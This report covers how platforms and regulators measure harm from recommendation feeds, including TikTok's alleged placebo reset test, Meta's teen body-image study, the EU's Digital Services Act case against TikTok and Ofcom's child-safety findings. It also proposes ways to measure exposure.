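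Before the test, a product manager in TikTok's digital wellbeing team objected that a feature about transparency and control "completely conflicts" with a placebo group. Another employee defended the method as a common way to test products. A TikTok spokesperson says the allegations mischaracterise how Algo Refresh works and that the company, like most others, regularly tests new features. TikTok has broadly denied New York's claims.

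Randomising among people who press the reset button, and letting all of them believe that it worked, isolates the effect of the reset. People who press the button are presumably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing those two groups would be misleading. Pressing the button might also change someone's behaviour by itself, for instance by making them pay more attention to what they watch.

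TikTok could have learned nearly as much without the deception. It could have told everyone who pressed the button that the reset would take effect within a week, then randomly chosen who got it at once and who had to wait. Patients in a medical trial normally know that they may receive a placebo, but these users allegedly didn't know that they might not get the reset. Their case is also worse in one respect than that of the hold-out group, because they had explicitly asked for the change and the system allegedly kept following their engagement signals instead.

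A fake button could also damage later monitoring, because someone who presses it and sees no improvement may never press it again, leaving TikTok with less evidence of who wants to escape their feed. New York alleges that even the working version reset recommendations for only 200 videos before the system brought back the user's earlier history. A typical user of the Chinese platform in the sleep experiment would watch that many in half a day.

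### What Instagram asked its users

Surveys can record how people felt about what they watched, which engagement logs don't show. The Wall Street Journal (2021) published internal research in which teenagers, unprompted, blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression. Dir.bg's *Марк Зукърбърг искал по-малко проучвания за вредата от Instagram* repeats another finding from that research, that 32% of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies felt worse after using the app. These answers are the respondents' own judgements about cause and may be mistaken.

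Survey questions can also cover much more than the feed. In a 2021 survey, nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Meta replied that the figure for sexual images came from a survey, not a review of posts (The Indian Express, *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing*). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that most sexually explicit images arrive in private messages. If so, a better recommender would barely change the figure for sexual images.

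Meta combined survey responses with viewing data in a study that Reuters reported in October 2025, citing an internal document. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. The researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what those teenagers had seen on the platform over three months.

They were looking for "eating disorder adjacent content", which included prominent display of chests, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and material related to disordered eating or negative body image (The Star, *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens*, 2025). Instagram doesn't prohibit such posts.

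| | Teenagers | Share of what they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram | 223 | 10.5% |
| Other participants | 926 | 3.3% |

The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* gives the group of 223 and both shares. 段 adds, in a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters story, that mature themes, risky behaviour, and violence and suffering made up 27% of what the teenagers with the most negative feelings saw, nearly double the share for the others.

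The definition includes a lot of ordinary fitness and fashion content, so the 10.5% isn't comparable with the shares of rule-breaking videos in the YouTube tests. The 10.5% is also an average, and could come from 22 teenagers whose feeds were about three-quarters such content and 201 who saw no more of it than everyone else.

### Which came first, the feed or the distress?

Meta's researchers cautioned that the study shows a correlation and that some teenagers may have sought this content out. The same figures could arise even if the feed had no effect on anyone's mood. If these posts made up 3.3% of every teenager's feed at first, those who already disliked their bodies might look at the posts for longer. The recommender, which treats viewing time as a sign of interest, could then raise the posts' share of those teenagers' feeds to 10.5%.

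Something else could also cause both the distress and the exposure. A teenage dancer might feel bad about her body because of what her teacher says, and see many posts about bodies because she follows other dancers. Or the feed may have caused the distress, or made existing distress worse, which then led to more of the same posts. A single survey followed by a sample of posts can't distinguish between these explanations.

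The study is still useful evidence about exposure. Teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw about three times as large a share of these posts as the others did. That could be a good reason to limit the posts even if nobody establishes whether they cause the bad feelings. Meta's spokesperson said the study shows the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and pointed to its plans to align what teenagers see with PG-13 film ratings.

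Such research only helps if it reaches the people who make decisions. According to Dir.bg, Mark Zuckerberg emailed colleagues the day after the 2021 revelations to ask whether Meta should change its approach to research on social issues, and observed that Apple avoids criticism by not doing much of it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Instagram aurait caché à son patron des données sur la sécurité* that in 2023 a Meta lawyer ordered some data on teenagers' safety removed from an internal presentation. Mosseri denied in court that he had told anyone to restrict his access to such data. Lawyers can use a company's measurements against it, so a company that measures nothing may look safer than one that documents a problem.

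Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that Instagram now lets American teenagers opt out of its algorithm, the first change under Meta's settlement over social media harms. Comparing teenagers who opt out with those who don't won't show how the feed affects mood, because teenagers who are worried about their feeds may be more likely to opt out.

Meta could learn more by limiting body-image posts for groups of teenagers in random order over three months. It would ask all of them the same question about their bodies before the launch and again just before the last group gets the limit. If 19% of teenagers without the limit often felt bad and 17% of those with it did, about 5,800 answers from each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The study would measure how teenagers felt rather than how long they stayed, and nobody would wait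 more than three months for the limit. Even that delay needs justifying because, according to 段, Meta's own advisers had already recommended limiting much of what these teenagers saw. It would be easier to defend if Meta couldn't launch the limit for everyone at once anyway.

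## The European Commission's case against TikTok and the duty to monitor

TikTok and Instagram chose to run the tests in the previous section, and could keep the results to themselves. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for harm that their design could cause, and to reduce it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties. In November 2026, it accused TikTok of failing at both in its For You feed.

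### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 34, risk assessment | At least once a year, and before launches that could seriously affect the risks, the platform assesses how its design could harm minors, public health or people's mental wellbeing, among other things |
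| 35, mitigation | The platform takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as testing and adapting its recommender |
| 37, audit | An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance every year, at the platform's expense |
| 40, data access | The platform gives regulators the data they need to check compliance. It gives qualifying researchers access to public data and, with a regulator's approval, to internal data |

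Article 34 covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a feed made a particular person ill. A correlation like the one Meta found between body-image posts and teenagers' distress could be enough to oblige a platform to investigate, even though it can't establish cause.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it couldn't assess the company's measures to protect minors because regulators were already investigating them. While it lasts, an investigation can therefore prevent outside audits of the risks that worry regulators most.

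Access to public data doesn't fill this gap, because a video's view count doesn't show whether a million people saw it once or a few thousand saw it among hundreds of similar videos. Researchers need internal data or donated viewing histories to study rabbit holes.

### Five findings and no fine

The Commission opened its case on 19 February 2024. Its announcement, quoted in BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024), already mentioned "rabbit hole effects". The dates below come from Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*, Computer Weekly's *European Commission* and the Commission's own announcements.

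| Date | Subject of the preliminary finding |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Transparency about advertising; closed in December 2025 with binding commitments |
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data |
| 6 February 2026 | Addictive design |
| 24 July 2026 | Safety of minors' accounts |
| 6 November 2026 | The rabbit hole effect |

The February finding concerned the recommender and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It also criticised TikTok's monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok has the data to calculate both. The company called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026).

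The July finding mainly concerned who could see minors' videos. *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data-protection regulator (IDPC), explains that TikTok could recommend public videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

*Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Világgazdaság article based on Politico's reporting, notes that none of the five findings has led to a fine. The European Commission (2026) still described the latest finding as preliminary in a monthly round-up on 30 November.

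### The loop as the Commission describes it

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. This is an induced covariate shift. If the videos also make someone unhappier with their body, and therefore more eager to watch the next one, there is also an induced concept shift.

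According to the technology-law society SCL, the Commission found two faults in TikTok's safeguards. Measures to diversify the feed don't reduce repetition enough, and the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something.

Diversification can fail even when it works as designed. A rule that stops two body-image videos from appearing in a row would still allow 200 of them in a feed of 400 videos a day, which is typical of the Chinese platform in the sleep experiment. TikTok's rule may be stricter, but any rule about the order of videos limits clustering more than the total.

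*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) also reports, citing an officials' briefing, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. A simple invented model shows how the button's effect could wear off. Each body-image video watched to the end adds 1 to the system's estimate of the user's interest, and pressing the button subtracts 10. If the user then watches two such videos a day to the end, the estimate returns to its original level in five days. Retraining could also undo the button's effect, as continuous training at YouTube Music undid manual adjustments to songs' scores.

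### The evidence and TikTok's reply

Officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because they believe the harm comes from repetition. All of these videos would count as harmless under a measure such as YouTube's violative view rate. According to Világgazdaság, the officials focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. The case therefore provides little evidence about political radicalisation.

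The Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging the evidence, which TikTok can examine and contest. The sample size of 20,000 videos doesn't show whether the sample reflects a few feeds or thousands, since one person watching 400 videos a day would see that many in 50 days. TikTok has objected that campaigners' test accounts don't behave like real teenagers, and the same objection might apply to the Commission's tests.

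TikTok rejects the finding. It told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how the platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control. The quoted statement doesn't identify the inaccuracies, so it is unclear whether TikTok disputes the weight on viewing time, the effect of the button or something else.

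The Commission must now consider TikTok's response and consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Computer Weekly mentions reported hopes of $186 billion in revenue for 2025, a figure that probably covers all of ByteDance. Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion, but neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes its global revenue.

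The TikTok case could also end without a fine. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*). Meta can put a reporting form within two clicks, and anyone can check that it has done so. A commitment to make a feed less repetitive would be much harder to write and to verify.

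### More weight on explicit preferences

According to SCL, the Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly.

The first two alter how the system turns behaviour into a ranking. An invented example shows what they might do. A recommender scores each video as

score = predicted share watched − *w* × predicted chance of pressing "not interested"

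Ella and Noor each watch 80% of a typical body-image video and 50% of a typical comedy video. Ella wants fewer body-image videos. She presses the button on 5% of them and likes 4%. Noor wants more body-image videos, so she never presses the button on them and likes 10%. Both press the button on 1% of comedy videos and like 6%. Each cell in the table gives the score of a body-image video, then the score of a comedy video.

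| Scoring rule | Ella | Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing, with *w* = 2 | 0.70 / 0.48 | 0.80 / 0.48 |
| Viewing, with *w* = 10 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.80 / 0.40 |
| Likes instead of viewing, with *w* = 2 | −0.06 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0.04 |

Either change puts comedy first for Ella, but the heavier weight does so only if *w* is above 7.5, so a modest increase would leave her feed as it was. Neither change helps Noor. If she has an eating disorder, the content she asks for may be a symptom of it, and only a limit on repetition would reduce how much of it she sees.

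Recent evidence on this remedy is indirect. The 2025 audit of X by Milli and colleagues suggests that there is a gap that explicit preferences could close, but changing the weights achieved little in Li and Gao's simulation. Those changes mostly shifted weight from one kind of engagement to another, so a heavy weight on "not interested" might do better.

### A feed without viewing time

Disabling viewing time would be a bigger change, though engineers could interpret "disabling" narrowly. Viewing time can affect which candidates the system selects, the history it uses to describe a user, and the outcome it learns to predict. If TikTok removed viewing time only from the final score, the system could still select body-image videos for Ella because she had watched similar ones to the end.

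Without seeing the code, a regulator could test whether viewing time still influences the feed. It would run many pairs of new accounts that like and search for the same things, with one account in each pair watching body-image videos in full and the other skipping them. If viewing time no longer has any influence, the two groups' feeds should differ only by chance. The 2026 drift audit of TikTok can't provide this comparison because its accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every relevant video.

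The change would also make dislikes harder to detect. Someone who skips a video after one second usually dislikes it, but without that signal the system would have to wait for them to press a button, which they may never do. Using such signals also carries risks. Pinterest's one-second penalty helped overall but put off less regular users.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would probably rely more on likes and comments, and creators would ask for them more often. The Commission's account of the loop also includes likes, so removing viewing time would weaken the loop but not end it. People who watch distressing videos but rarely like them could still benefit a lot.

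The Commission's separate KIDS Act proposal, introduced in September 2026, is weaker on this point. It would prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to children, Martin reports. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Under a literal reading, a feed could comply by combining a thousand engagement signals with one survey answer, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how the final text defines it.

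### Controls that people have to find

Better controls can help users interrupt the loop, but only if they use them, and few may do so. The Act already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, an official told Politico, according to Világgazdaság. If that share applies to all 170 million EU users, it is about 340,000 people.

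The low figure could mean that nearly everyone prefers a personalised feed, or that few people know about the alternative. TikTok could find out which by showing a random group of users both options on the opening screen, letting them try each for a week, and then asking which they want to keep. Turning off personalisation is also a drastic step for someone who only wants fewer dieting videos.

In February, the Commission judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents, which is another reason for caution. A more visible "not interested" button would be useful only if pressing it had a lasting effect, which the Commission says it now lacks. Making an ineffective button easier to find would raise the number of presses, and a platform might report that as progress.

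### Testing after the change

Although regular testing doesn't change the loop by itself, it would let TikTok notice when a safeguard stops working or backfires, as the sleep reminders on the Chinese platform did.

The measured effect of a feed control depends on how long the test runs. Suppose 40 of every 100 videos in someone's feed are about body image. After the person presses "not interested", the number falls to 10 in the next 100 videos, but after 2,000 videos it is back up to 35 in every 100. A short test would show a fall of 75%, and a longer one a fall of 12.5%. The Commission's complaint is essentially that TikTok's controls have little lasting effect, as in the longer test.

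One of the UK regulator's demands in March 2026 was an end to product testing on children. The demand was about launching new features before assessing their risks, but a strict reading could also discourage the randomised comparisons that show whether a safeguard works. A staged launch, like the one proposed earlier for Instagram, could meet the demand and still allow those comparisons.

### Ofcom and the feeds of British children

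The UK's Online Safety Act sets platforms' duties by category of content. According to Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, platforms must not make pornography or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders available to under-18s. They must also avoid pushing other harmful content, such as violent material and dangerous challenges, into children's feeds.

The British approach is stricter than the European one for the listed categories, but the Commission's case concerns videos that may fall outside them. "What I eat in a day", one of the trends that officials mentioned, is not obviously eating-disorder content, and a single video about sadness isn't suicide content. In October 2026 Ofcom asked for body-stigma and depression content to be added to the list of priority harms, according to Rebel News' *Ofcom finds no significant change for children* (2026), a partisan source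 that quotes the regulator's report. A longer list would bring the two approaches closer, but the British one would still need a way to deal with videos that are harmful only in large numbers. The British duties on children's feeds also don't cover vulnerable adults, whom the Commission's finding includes.

Ofcom's statements became more critical over the year. In March, it told six companies to stop pushing harmful content to children. In May, Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube had committed to no significant changes and maintained that their feeds were already safe. Ofcom had demanded information about the systems used by TikTok, YouTube and Meta, and was considering using newer powers to inspect those systems remotely or commission expert reports.

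Ofcom opened an investigation of TikTok on or shortly before 16 July, according to Tate (2026), *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*. It then published its first statutory report on the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026). The proportion of children who encountered harmful content had not changed significantly in the nine months after the duties took effect in July 2025, although some services, including YouTube, had improved, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*. The report doesn't cover the period after Ofcom increased its pressure in spring 2026.

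Ofcom also found that boys who view motivational and self-improvement content can quickly move on to misogynistic and racist posts, according to UA.News' *Ofcom finds no reduction in share of children seeing harmful content*, which cites The Guardian. This resembles the drift through mixed viewers in the simulations, but the news summary doesn't show whether recommendations led the boys to those posts.

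### Why a survey can miss a safer feed

In Ofcom's tracking survey, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing or hearing harmful content online over four weeks in late 2025, about the same as before the duties took effect. This figure is a poor measure of whether feeds have changed. When asked about one particular instance, only 35% said they had been scrolling their feed, and much of the harmful content was bullying, which reaches children in many ways besides feeds.

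The question also does not distinguish between seeing one harmful video and seeing 200. In a hypothetical group of 100 children, 27 see no harmful videos, 63 see two each and ten see 200 each. A new safeguard then reduces the number from 200 to 20 for each of those ten children.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children who saw any harmful video | 73% | 73% |
| Harmful videos seen by all 100 children | 2,126 | 326 |
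| Average among the ten most exposed | 200 | 20 |

The survey result stays the same even though total exposure has fallen by 85%. Ofcom is still right to be concerned, since none of this suggests that feeds have improved, but it would need viewing data to find out whether they had.

A planned ban on social media for under-16s will make British figures harder to interpret. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* lists TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X among the platforms the ban would cover, and Eastern Eye expects it to start in spring 2027. A 14-year-old who gets past the age check will appear in a platform's data as older, so the platform could report no harmful recommendations to under-16s while some still receive many.

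### What a regulator would need to measure

A regulator would need to count how many videos on a sensitive theme each person sees over several weeks, and look at the most exposed users as well as the average. As with the violative view rate, reviewers should label old and new samples by the same rule. Annual risk reports won't provide this consistency because TikTok, according to Scott and Jahangir, was among the companies that reworked their metrics in 2026.

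Detecting a change in rare cases requires a lot of data. If one user in 1,000 has a feed dominated by body-image videos, and a redesign cuts that to one in 2,000, a regulator would need about 47,000 viewing histories from before and another 47,000 from after to detect the change reliably. That is more than the donated collection of TikTok data from over 10,000 young people in the UK, but a tiny fraction of TikTok's own logs. Regulators can demand such data under Article 40, and could use software to label the videos and have people check a sample.

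A fall in exposure could still have an outside cause, such as a dieting trend going out of fashion. To rule this out, TikTok could introduce the redesign in randomly chosen groups of countries a few weeks apart. The comparison might be slightly less accurate because the recommender learns from users across countries, but it would be far better than only comparing exposure before and after the redesign.

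The regulator should also measure whether people can escape a theme, by recording how much of it remains in their feeds a day, a week and a month after they press "not interested" or start skipping it. Someone like Noor never tries to escape, so her case needs a separate measure. Surveys that ask people how they feel after using the app, linked to what they saw, could show whether less repetition helps them.

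Finally, before seeing the data, the regulator would have to decide what result counts as safe. It might require, for example, that fewer than one teenager in 10,000 sees more than 50 body-image videos a week, and that pressing "not interested" still halves exposure a month later. Doctors can advise on such limits, but it is a political decision how much risk to accept and how much to restrict videos that most people watch without harm.
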